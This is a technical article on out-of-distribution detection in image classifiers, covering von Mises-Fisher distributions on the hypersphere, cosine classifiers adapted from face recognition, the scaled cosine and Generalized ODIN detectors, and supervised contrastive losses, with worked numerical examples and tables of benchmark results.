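# Hyperspherical embeddings and von Mises-Fisher training for out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

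## Detecting unfamiliar images by the direction of their features

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the picture belongs to none of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to share features that separate them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such pictures so that a system can flag them or hand them to a person instead of naming a class. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel worried, among other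 things, that a medical diagnosis model might classify difficult cases with high confidence when it should refer them to a human.

Before a neural network assigns a class label to an image, it turns the image into a vector, a long list of numbers that has a length and a direction. Some detection methods divide this vector by its length, which puts every image on the surface of a sphere of radius one. The sphere is called a hypersphere because the vector contains a hundred or more numbers. Training gathers the vectors of each class around a common direction, and an image whose vector points away from all these directions counts as unfamiliar. Many of these methods describe each class with a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, the spherical counterpart of the normal distribution.

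### The task and its two usual measures

In-distribution (ID) images come from the kind of data, and the classes, that the classifier was trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images belong to none of those classes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a new photograph of a truck is ID and a photograph of an apple is OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog is still ID, because dog is one of the ten classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability mass falls in regions where the ID distribution has practically none.

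Some OOD images are much harder to detect than others. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues classify CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because both contain photographs of objects. These datasets include new classes, such as bottles and apples, but their images are the same general kind as the training data. The far-OOD datasets contain handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes (Places365), which differ from CIFAR-10 in both content and low-level statistics.

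A detector computes an OOD score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. In *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a higher score means a more familiar image, so the detector accepts x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it otherwise. Developers typically use only ID data to choose λ, setting it so that the detector accepts a high share of ID images, often 95%. They cannot tune it on the OOD images because they do not know which ones the detector will encounter.

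FPR95 is the false positive rate, the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a random positive example (here an ID image) scores higher than a random negative one (an OOD image). An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect.

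Some made-up scores show how the two behave. Suppose a detector gives twenty ID images scores of 0.41, 0.62, eight values between 0.70 and 0.78, and ten values between 0.85 and 0.99. Accepting 95% of them means accepting nineteen, so the threshold is 0.62. Five OOD images receive the scores in the table.

| Score of the OOD image | Accepted at 0.62? | ID images with a higher score, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
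| 0.30 | no | 20 |
| 0.45 | no | 19 |
| 0.55 | no | 19 |
| 0.66 | yes | 18 |
| 0.80 | yes | 10 |

Two of the five OOD images are accepted as ID, so FPR95 is 40%. There are 100 ways to pair an ID image with an OOD image, and the ID image has the higher score in 86 of them, so AUROC is 86%. If the fourth OOD score drops from 0.66 to 0.61, FPR95 halves to 20%, but AUROC rises only to 87%. Real detectors show the same disparity. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compared two scores on one CIFAR-10 network, averaging over six OOD collections. One score had an FPR95 of 51.0% and an AUROC of 90.9%, and the other had an FPR95 of 33.0% and an AUROC of 91.9%. A modest shift of scores near the threshold can therefore improve FPR95 greatly.

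FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, the reverse of the convention above, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD images. On the made-up scores, catching at least 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five, which also flags ten of the twenty ID images and gives an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

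### Why softmax confidence can mislead

The vector that a network computes for an image is its embedding, or feature vector; call it h. An ordinary classifier holds a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k, and computes a score for the class, the logit:

f_k = w_k · h + b_k

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(k | x) = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each training image is −log p(correct class | x). To lower it, the network has to raise the correct logit relative to the others. The loss includes no images from outside the listed classes.

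Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the largest softmax probability as a baseline OOD score. Their CIFAR-10 network separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. But the probability itself is a poor measure of confidence. When given random Gaussian noise, a classifier for handwritten digits assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small increases in the logits into large changes in the output.

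Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up an input can push the confidence of a ReLU network, a very common type, arbitrarily close to 1. ReLU units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor α, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α, and the probability of the leading class tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear weights in a region.

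Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly cover real images, because pixel values have a fixed range. In their experiments, scaling random noise by a median factor of only 8.1 brought a CIFAR-10 network to 99.9% confidence, though most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. On real images, the same network's mean confidence was 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 test set, 0.80 for house numbers and 0.76 for CIFAR-100. Using confidence to detect OOD images gave an AUROC of about 85% on both house numbers and CIFAR-100, but the network still confidently classified many house numbers as airplanes, birds or trucks.

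### Direction without length

A dot product depends on two lengths and an angle:

w_k · h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

where θ_k is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of class k. The length ‖h‖, the feature norm, multiplies every class's logit alike. Leave out the biases and consider a two-class network whose logits differ by 1, which gives the leading class a probability of 73%. An embedding in exactly the same direction but twice as long gets 88%, and one five times as long gets 99.3%. The ranking of the classes has not changed, and neither has the angle to any of them.

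Normalisation replaces h by z = h/‖h‖, the hyperspherical embedding. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This keeps the proportions between the features but discards their overall strength, which can itself be evidence of whether an image is familiar. The practice is older than deep image classifiers. Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues (2005) considered text documents, among other data, in *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions*. A long article and a short one on the same subject have word counts that differ greatly in size but have similar proportions, and normalising removes the bias caused by document length.

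On the sphere, a class prototype μ_c is a unit vector that represents the typical direction of class c. The natural measure of closeness between an embedding z and the prototype is their cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is μ_c · z. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Euclidean distance gives the same ranking, because ‖z − μ_c‖² = 2 − 2 μ_c · z. A prototype can be computed by adding up the normalised embeddings of a class and rescaling the sum to length one, or by dividing the classifier's weight vector for the class by its length.

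### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

To say how unusual a direction is for a class, one needs a probability distribution over directions. The vMF distribution on the unit sphere in d dimensions has the density

p(z; μ, κ) = Z_d(κ) exp(κ μ · z)

Here μ is the mean direction and κ ≥ 0 the concentration. The density depends on z only through its cosine with μ, so it falls off equally on all sides. With κ = 10, it is e^5, or about 148, times higher at μ than at a point 60 degrees away. The factor Z_d(κ) makes the density integrate to one over the sphere. Writing ν for d/2 − 1, it is

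Z_d(κ) = κ^ν / ( (2π)^(ν+1) I_ν(κ) )

where I_ν is the modified Bessel function of the first kind, a standard special function that arises from integrating exp(κ cos θ) over the sphere. In three dimensions it reduces to something more familiar, Z_3(κ) = κ / (4π sinh κ). This is the case that Ronald Fisher treated in 1953, as *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (2024) recounts.

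At κ = 0 the exponential equals one everywhere, so the distribution is uniform and doesn't depend on μ. Z_d(0) is then one divided by the surface area of the sphere, as *Dually flat structure of von Mises-Fisher distributions* (2026) states explicitly. As κ grows, the probability concentrates around μ. By the distance formula above, exp(κ μ · z) is proportional to exp(−κ‖z − μ‖²/2), so the vMF distribution is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1/κ in every direction, restricted to the sphere. For large κ, nearly all of the mass lies on a patch so small that the sphere is almost flat there, and the vMF distribution is approximately an ordinary normal distribution with equal variance in every direction, which shrinks to the point μ as κ goes to infinity.

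Banerjee and colleagues mention a further reason to choose it: among all densities on the sphere with a given average vector, the vMF has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond that average. They also give the maximum-likelihood estimates. For μ the estimate is the rescaled sum of the data, which is the first recipe for a prototype above. For κ it is the solution of

I_(d/2)(κ) / I_(d/2−1)(κ) = r

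where r is the average cosine between the data and the estimated mean direction. This equation has no closed solution, but κ ≈ (rd − r³)/(1 − r²) comes close.

The concentration that a given κ represents depends strongly on the dimension. By the approximation, an average cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a κ of about 10 in three dimensions, but about 600 in 128 dimensions, the size of the embeddings that Ming and colleagues use. In 128 dimensions, a vMF distribution with κ = 10 has an average cosine of only 0.08. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to right angles with any given direction, so the density has to rise very steeply toward the mean direction to outweigh so much area.

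### From densities to class probabilities

Suppose each class c has its own vMF distribution, with mean direction μ_c and concentration κ_c, and makes up a share π_c of the data. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an embedding z belongs to class c, the class posterior:

P(c | z) = π_c Z_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_c · z) / Σ_j π_j Z_d(κ_j) exp(κ_j μ_j · z)

Hasnat, Bohné and colleagues (2017), in *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning*, a paper on face verification, simplified this by giving all classes equal shares and one common κ. Their argument was that the classifier should not favour a class for having more training images or less varied ones. The shares π and the normaliser Z_d(κ) are then the same in every term, and both cancel:

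P(c | z) = exp(μ_c · z / τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / τ), with τ = 1/κ

The Bessel function cancels, leaving a softmax of cosines divided by a temperature τ. Hasnat and colleagues note that, unlike the ordinary softmax classifier, this one has unit-length features and class weights, no biases, and one additional parameter, κ. Training a network with cross-entropy on scaled cosines therefore fits the posterior of this vMF model, even if the person training it had no distribution in mind. The cancellation requires all classes to share the same κ. If concentrations differ between classes, Z_d(κ_c) stays in the formula and acts like a bias for each class.

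The κ in such a loss sets how sharply the softmax reacts to differences in cosine, and is a poor guide to how tightly a class has gathered around its prototype. Ming and colleagues train with τ = 0.1, so κ = 10, in 128 dimensions. If the images of a class end up with an average cosine of 0.9 to their prototype, the best-fitting concentration is the 600 computed above. Normalised logits cannot exceed κ, which prevents long feature vectors from inflating the probability, but high confidence is still possible. With κ = 10 and ten classes, an embedding that lies on one prototype and at right angles to the other nine gets a probability of 0.9996 for that class, even if the image is OOD.

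### The same posterior at very different densities

Cancelling the normaliser does not harm classification, but the softmax also loses other information. Comparing two inputs in an example with two classes and κ = 10 shows this loss.

Input A has a cosine of 0.9 to the first prototype and 0.7 to the second. The exponentials are e^9 ≈ 8,103 and e^7 ≈ 1,097, so the posterior of the first class is 8,103/9,200, or 0.88. Input B has cosines of 0.3 and 0.1. Its exponentials are e^3 ≈ 20.1 and e^1 ≈ 2.7, so the posterior is 20.1/22.8, also 0.88. The posteriors match because the softmax depends only on the difference between the cosines, which is 0.2 in both cases. But the vMF density of the first class is Z_d(10) e^9 at A and Z_d(10) e^3 at B, so it is about 403 (e^6) times higher at A.

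If the two prototypes are 60 degrees apart, about 91% of B's squared length lies at right angles to both of them, compared with 11% for A. B therefore consists mostly of features that are typical of neither class. These features don't help a classifier choose between the two classes, so it can ignore them without losing accuracy, but they are the main evidence about whether B belongs to either class.

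The cross-entropy loss depends only on the posterior, so a training image placed like A and one placed like B have the same loss. Training still tends to pull images towards their class prototypes, because moving closer to the correct prototype and away from the others widens the gap between the cosines. Ming and colleagues therefore call this loss the compactness loss, but it has no separate term for closeness, which is a by-product of widening the gap.

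The missing information is easy to recover at test time from the denominator of the softmax, Σ_j exp(κ μ_j · z). With equal class shares, this sum is proportional to the density of the whole mixture at z, which is the average of the class densities. In the example, the sum is 9,200 for A and 22.8 for B, again a ratio of 403. The energy score of Liu and colleagues applies the same idea to ordinary classifiers by replacing the largest probability with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. They show that one network classified a CIFAR-10 photograph with confidence 1.0 and a house number with confidence 0.99, while the logarithms of the sums were 11.19 and 7.11. Ordinary logits also contain the feature norm and the biases, so their sum of exponentials is not a vMF density. But adding the same amount to every logit still changes the energy score and leaves the softmax unchanged,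 as in the vMF case.

A density over embeddings can still fail if the embeddings do not separate ID from OOD images. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, which accounts for the spread of the features, and got an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The network had placed dogs among the cats because its training did not require features that distinguish them. They also found the problem in larger networks. Even with a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, a linear classifier that had seen both ID and OOD features fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard near-OOD set. They treat this as the minimum shortfall for any score computed from those features.

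These experiments don't establish their conclusion that detectors built on classifiers of known classes are fundamentally misconceived, since a detector can be useful without being perfect. But the dog experiment is relevant to hyperspherical methods. If a dog's features point the same way as a cat's, dividing them by their length doesn't change their direction, so no density on the sphere can separate the two. Training therefore has to give dogs and cats different directions without using any dog images.

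## Cosine classifiers, from face recognition to OOD detection, 2017–2020

Face recognition poses a similar problem to OOD detection, because a system has to tell apart people who were not in its training data. In 2017 and 2018, face recognition researchers designed cosine classifiers, which learn to separate people by the angles between feature vectors. In 2019 and 2020, two groups adapted these classifiers to detect OOD inputs.

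### Why face recognition uses angles

*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes closed-set from open-set face recognition. In the closed-set case, everyone to be recognized also appears in the training data, so an ordinary classifier with one output per person is enough. In the open-set case, the people are new and the classifier has no output for them. Developers therefore discard the output layer after training and use the remaining network to compute embeddings. They judge whether two photographs show the same person by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For this to work without error, the two least similar photographs of one person must still have more similar embeddings than any photographs of two different people.

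The ordinary softmax loss does not train a network to produce embeddings for comparison by angle alone. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, point out that it does not directly raise the similarity between photographs of the same person. A network can also lower the loss on an easy photograph by lengthening its embedding, which does not help when the comparison ignores length. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, observe that easy photographs get much longer embeddings than hard ones, so training does less to improve the angles.

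### Four losses and their margins

SphereFace sets every bias in the ordinary logit to zero and gives every class weight length one, which leaves ‖h‖ cos θ_k. The predicted class is the one whose weight makes the smallest angle with the embedding, but the embedding's length still affects the loss. *NormFace* (2017) also normalises the embedding and multiplies all the cosines by a common scale s, so the logit becomes s cos θ_k. The softmax over these logits is the vMF posterior of the previous section, with s in place of κ.

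With these logits, the boundary between two classes lies halfway between their weight vectors, and images of two different people can lie close together on opposite sides of it. SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace therefore add a margin m. During training, they compute the logit of the correct class as if the image were farther from that class than it is, so the network has to move the image closer to compensate.

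| Loss | Class weights | Embeddings | Logit of the correct class | Value replacing cos θ at 30° | At 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NormFace | length 1 | length 1 | s cos θ | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| SphereFace | length 1 | own length | ‖h‖ cos(mθ) | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| CosFace | length 1 | length 1 | s (cos θ − m) | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| ArcFace | length 1 | length 1 | s cos(θ + m) | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The last two columns use the margins that Deng, Guo and colleagues found best in *ArcFace* (2018): 1.35 for SphereFace, 0.35 for CosFace and 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) for ArcFace.

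SphereFace creates its margin by multiplying the angle by m, so the margin shrinks to zero as the angle does. Wang and colleagues object that the margin is therefore smallest for people who look alike, whose class weights lie close together. The original SphereFace also required m to be a whole number, and its developers had to mix in the ordinary softmax loss to keep training stable. A later controlled comparison, *Unifying Margin Based Softmax Losses in Face Recognition* (2023), found that the margins are fundamentally alike, though some are harder to optimise.

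In face recognition, much of the benefit of cosine classifiers came from the margin. When Deng and colleagues normalised weights and embeddings without adding a margin, accuracy on two of their benchmarks was lower than with ordinary softmax. The OOD detectors described below don't use a margin.

### Why cosines need a scale

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, which is too narrow a range for the softmax. Without scaling (s = 1), an image with a cosine of 1 with its own class and −1 with every other class would have a probability of only 45% for the correct class with ten classes, and 7% with a hundred. Even this is better separation than several classes can actually achieve. The loss therefore stays high however good the embeddings are, which the survey *Deep Face Recognition* (2018) also reports as proved.

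Wang and colleagues derive the smallest scale at which an image lying exactly on its class weight can reach probability P. For C classes spread as evenly as possible over the sphere,

s ≥ ((C − 1)/C) · log( (C − 1) P / (1 − P) )

For P = 0.99 the bound is 6.1 with ten classes, 9.1 with a hundred and 13.8 with ten thousand. CosFace and ArcFace use s = 64, far above the bound. But without a margin, a lead of 0.1 in cosine at s = 64 already gives odds of about 600 to 1 over a rival class, so moving the image still closer to its own class barely lowers the loss. At s = 16 the same lead gives odds of only about 5 to 1.

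### The scaled cosine detector

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) wrote in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* that they knew of no earlier attempt to detect OOD images with these losses. Their classifier, which most resembles NormFace, normalises both class weights and embeddings and is trained with cross-entropy on ID images alone. The OOD score is the largest cosine, max_k cos θ_k. It separates inputs A and B of the previous section, which have the same softmax probability but largest cosines of 0.9 and 0.3.

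The main novelty is the scale. NormFace learns one value of s for the whole dataset, and CosFace and ArcFace fix it by hand. Techapanurak and colleagues compute it separately for each image:

s = exp( BN(w_s · h + b_s) )

Here h is the embedding before normalisation, and w_s and b_s are learned with the rest of the network. BN is batch normalisation, which rescales a value by its mean and spread over a batch of training images. The exponential keeps s positive. Since s multiplies every cosine equally, it doesn't change the predicted class or the OOD score. But it changes the probabilities, so the length of h can still affect the training loss.

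The detector also has a simpler final stage than the face models. Networks such as ResNet end by averaging the outputs of ReLU units, which are never negative. Face models add another linear layer so that the embeddings can cover the whole sphere. Techapanurak and colleagues omit that layer and use the averaged features directly. Because these features are never negative, no two embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart, and in d dimensions they all lie in a 1/2^d fraction of the sphere.

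Finally, they switch off weight decay in the output layer. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, but after normalisation the lengths of the class weights don't affect the loss. They justify the single layer and the missing weight decay only by experiment.

### Testing without prior access to the OOD data

The strongest detectors of the time had hyperparameters to tune. ODIN, by Liang, Li and Srikant, divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters each image before taking the largest softmax probability. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues measures distances to the class means in several layers of the network and combines them by logistic regression. Researchers usually tuned both methods separately for each OOD dataset, using images from that dataset. Techapanurak and colleagues object that developers are unlikely to have such images in practice.

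They therefore adopted the "less-biased" evaluation that Shafaei, Schmidt and Little had proposed, in which researchers tune a detector on one OOD dataset, test it on all the others, and repeat this with each dataset as the tuning set. The scaled cosine detector has nothing to tune, so its results are the same under both evaluations. The table gives AUROC in percent for DenseNet classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

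| OOD images | Softmax baseline | ODIN, tuned on the same / other sets | Mahalanobis, tuned on the same / other sets | Scaled cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 77.4 | 91.6 / 80.2 | 96.5 / 68.9 | 96.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 77.1 | 88.1 / 86.1 | 96.8 / 75.3 | 97.8 |
| Food photographs | 84.4 | 90.8 / 83.9 | 67.1 / 62.7 | 90.8 |

Without the right OOD data, the Mahalanobis detector fell below the softmax baseline on all three datasets. Its results also varied widely across tuning sets, with a standard deviation of almost 30 points on house numbers.

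The gap was much smaller for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector, tuned on other datasets, reached 98.6% on house numbers and 97.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet, compared with 99.5% and 97.7% for the scaled cosine. When tuned on the target dataset, the Mahalanobis detector could also outperform the scaled cosine, as it did on resized Tiny ImageNet with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (97.8% against 95.8%).

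Techapanurak and colleagues also found that the widely used cropped versions of Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a set of scene photographs, had a black frame two pixels wide that a detector could use to identify them as OOD. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, removing the frame from the Tiny ImageNet crops lowered ODIN's AUROC from 94.5% to 88.5%, but lowered the scaled cosine's by only 0.6 points.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the new detector scored lowest on STL-10, a set of ordinary object photographs, at 90.3% with DenseNet and 88.9% with Wide ResNet. The experiments did not include the harder test of detecting CIFAR-100 images with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

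### How much the scale contributes

Techapanurak and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time, using a Wide ResNet with resized Tiny ImageNet as the OOD data. The AUROC results, in percent, were as follows.

| Classifier | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline | 89.2 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary logits times a predicted scale | 95.7 | 88.7 |
| Cosine, s = 16 | 94.1 | 82.8 |
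| Cosine, s = 32 | 96.5 | 89.0 |
| Cosine, s = 64 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Cosine, s = 128 | 62.0 | 94.8 |
| Cosine, predicted scale | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| Cosine, predicted scale, no weight decay on the output layer | 97.7 | 95.8 |
| Cosine, predicted scale, extra linear layer | 94.7 | 87.6 |
| Cosine, predicted scale, extra linear layer, no weight decay on the output layer | 89.9 | 87.0 |

A fixed scale of s = 64, copied from face recognition, works almost as well as the full method on CIFAR-100 but does worse than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10. The best fixed scale was larger for a hundred classes than for ten, which agrees with the direction of Wang and colleagues' bound. Tuning a fixed scale for detection would require OOD images, and predicting the scale avoids that tuning.

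The second row is harder to explain by direction alone, because multiplying ordinary, unnormalised logits by a predicted scale gave well over half of the full method's improvement on both datasets. Switching off weight decay helps with the single layer but hurts with the extra one. These comparisons come from one network and one OOD dataset, so the exact ranking may not hold for others.

Techapanurak and colleagues leave open why their method works. In two-dimensional plots of the features, their network's classes looked less compact than the standard network's but overlapped less with the OOD images. Such plots distort distances, but these do not support the idea that tighter classes explain the improvement.

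### Generalized ODIN: the logit as a quotient

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, arrived at nearly the same classifier by a different route. They start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities assume that the image is ID. Writing d for "the image is ID", the rule of conditional probability gives

p(k | d, x) = p(k, d | x) / p(d | x)

If an unfamiliar image has a 10% probability of being ID and a 9% probability of being both ID and a dog, the classifier's probability for dog is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. Either the numerator or the denominator would show that the image is unfamiliar, but dividing one by the other removes that information.

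Training on ID images alone cannot identify the two parts, because it includes no examples of images that are not ID. Hsu and colleagues instead build the form of the quotient into the logit:

f_k(x) = h_k(x) / g(x), with g(x) = σ( BN(w_g · h + b_g) )

Here h_k(x) is a number for class k, h alone is the embedding, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps g between 0 and 1. Hsu and colleagues argue that when an image matches its class poorly, h_k is small, and the network can still reduce the loss by making g small. Both h_k and g would then be small for unfamiliar images. This argument assumes that the correct class already has the largest h_k. If another class does, a smaller g increases that class's lead and raises the loss.

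They tried three versions of h_k: the ordinary logit (an inner product plus a bias), the negative squared Euclidean distance between the embedding and the class weight, and the cosine. The table shows their AUROC for a ResNet-34, averaged here over house numbers and five sets of photographs. The columns headed "g = 1" leave out the divisor.

| Form of h_k | CIFAR-10, g = 1 | CIFAR-10, learned g | CIFAR-100, g = 1 | CIFAR-100, learned g | CIFAR-100, g itself as the score |
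| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner product | 89.8 | 98.0 | 76.6 | 82.6 | 63.2 |
| Euclidean | 92.6 | 97.7 | 74.3 | 93.5 | 56.7 |
| Cosine | 75.1 | 97.3 | 62.2 | 92.5 | 46.2 |

The divisor helps every form, and the cosine most. But setting g = 1 fixes the cosine's scale at 1, which is too small to produce confident probabilities even for perfect embeddings. The comparison therefore shows that cosines need a scale larger than 1, but not whether a learned scale is better than a well-chosen constant, which Techapanurak and colleagues did test.

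Hsu and colleagues chose the cosine form, which discards the feature norm, for their main results because it was the most robust across networks and numbers of classes. Distances that keep the norm were often as effective, however. With DenseNet and the image perturbation described below, the cosine form beat the Euclidean form on all six of these OOD datasets for CIFAR-100. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, also with perturbation, the Euclidean form did better on five of the six.

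### Is g more than a scale?

In the cosine form, g has the same role as the scale used by Techapanurak and colleagues. Since 1/σ(u) = 1 + exp(−u), dividing by g multiplies each cosine by 1 + exp(−BN(w_g · h + b_g)). Techapanurak and colleagues multiply it by exp(BN(w_s · h + b_s)). Learned weights can absorb the minus sign, so the only real difference is the added 1, which keeps the scale above 1. Both methods score an image by its largest cosine, and neither applies weight decay to the class weights. With the same type of DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, their AUROCs on these six datasets differ by at most about 1.4 points, even though only Hsu and colleagues alter the test images. Both methods lose a little ID accuracy.

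Hsu and colleagues nevertheless argue that g is more than a scale, because in many experiments g alone detects OOD images better than the baseline does. This holds for the inner-product and Euclidean forms on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, g did worse than the baseline in all three forms, and in the cosine form it averaged slightly below chance. Hsu and colleagues suspect overfitting. Randomly dropping 70% of the features during training raised the AUROC of the cosine form's g to between 74% and 90% on the six datasets, but lowered that of the largest cosine. These results only weakly support interpreting g as the probability that an image is ID.

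### Perturbing images without OOD data

Generalized ODIN alters the input as ODIN does but sets the size of the change differently. The method shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the OOD score S. Liang and colleagues had found that this tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them. They searched 21 values of ε for each OOD dataset, using a mixture of ID and OOD images. Hsu and colleagues tried six values and kept the one that gave ID validation images the highest total score, which requires no OOD images or class labels.

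With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, the perturbation raised the cosine form's AUROC from 91.8% to 95.9% on resized Tiny ImageNet but lowered it from 93.6% to 93.2% on house numbers. On CIFAR-10, it made several results slightly worse. The perturbation also requires a backward pass for every test image, which the scaled cosine detector avoids.

Among methods without access to OOD data, the complete detector did very well on the usual small-image tests. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it had an FPR95 of 23% on house numbers, compared with 57% for the Mahalanobis detector, 65% for ODIN and 81% for the softmax baseline.

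Hsu and colleagues then tested the effects of new classes and new picture styles separately, using DomainNet, which contains photographs, sketches and other drawings of 345 classes. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on several other parts of the collection. The AUROCs for three of those parts were as follows.

| Test images | Softmax baseline | Generalized ODIN, cosine form |
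| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of new classes | 75.1 | 69.8 |
| Sketches of the trained classes | 75.5 | 84.5 |
| Quick drawings of new classes | 80.5 | 97.4 |

The cosine detector was better than the baseline at detecting a change of style, but worse when only the class was new. A sketch of a trained class isn't OOD by the definition used here. Part of the detector's success on benchmarks may therefore come from differences in how the images look, which don't help it recognise an unknown kind of object in an ordinary photograph.

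## Contrastive training and distance scores, 2020–2022

Contrastive learning compares images with one another, whereas a cosine classifier compares each image with one learned weight vector per class. Contrastive training turns the embeddings of related images towards each other and away from those of other images in the batch. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups built OOD detectors on networks trained this way, scoring a new image by its distance from the training embeddings.

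### Two views of every image

SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, needs no class labels. It makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each of the N images in a batch, for example by cropping the image and changing its colours. The network then computes a unit-length vector z for each of the 2N views. Take one view as the anchor i. The other view of the same image, j, is its positive, and the remaining 2N − 2 views are its negatives. The loss for this anchor is

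L_i = −log [ exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ_(a≠i) exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

The contrastive loss is again cross-entropy on scaled cosines, but it compares each image's embedding with those of the other images in the batch instead of with class weights. The lower the temperature τ, the more the nearest negatives dominate the sum.

The main network, the encoder, passes its output to a small extra network called the projection head, which maps it to the vector z. The loss acts on z, and developers discard the head after training. Chen and colleagues found that a nonlinear head substantially improves the encoder's features. They also found that the choice of image alterations is critical, and that contrastive training gains more than supervised training from large batches and long runs.

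### Supervised contrastive loss

Without labels, two photographs of different cats are negatives, and training pushes them apart. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, corrected this with a loss known as SupCon, which treats every other view of the anchor's class as a positive. Writing P(i) for this set of positives, the loss is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_(p∈P(i)) log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_(a≠i) exp(z_i · z_a / τ) ]

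The encoder outputs a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the projection head reduces it to 128. Both vectors are normalised, and the temperature τ is 0.1. A linear classifier, trained afterwards on the frozen encoder output, classifies the images.

A hypothetical batch contains two images of cats and one of a truck, with two views of each image. The anchor is one view of the first cat, which leaves five views to compare it with.

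| Compared view | Cosine with the anchor | exp(cosine / 0.1) | Share of the sum | −log of the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cat, other view | 0.9 | 8,103 | 93.5% | 0.07 |
| Second cat, view 1 | 0.6 | 403 | 4.7% | 3.07 |
| Second cat, view 2 | 0.5 | 148 | 1.7% | 4.07 |
| Truck, view 1 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.09% | not a positive |
| Truck, view 2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% | not a positive |

The label-free loss is 0.07, so training can learn almost nothing more from this anchor. The SupCon loss, which averages the last column over the three cat views, is 2.40. Its minimum with three positives is log 3, or 1.10, reached when the three have equal shares and the truck has practically none. Training with SupCon therefore continues to pull the second cat towards the first.

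Averaging the three shares before taking the logarithm gives a loss of 1.10, which is already the minimum, although the second cat is still 53 to 60 degrees away. Khosla and colleagues tried both orders on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. Accuracy was 78.7% with the sum outside the logarithm and 67.4% with it inside.

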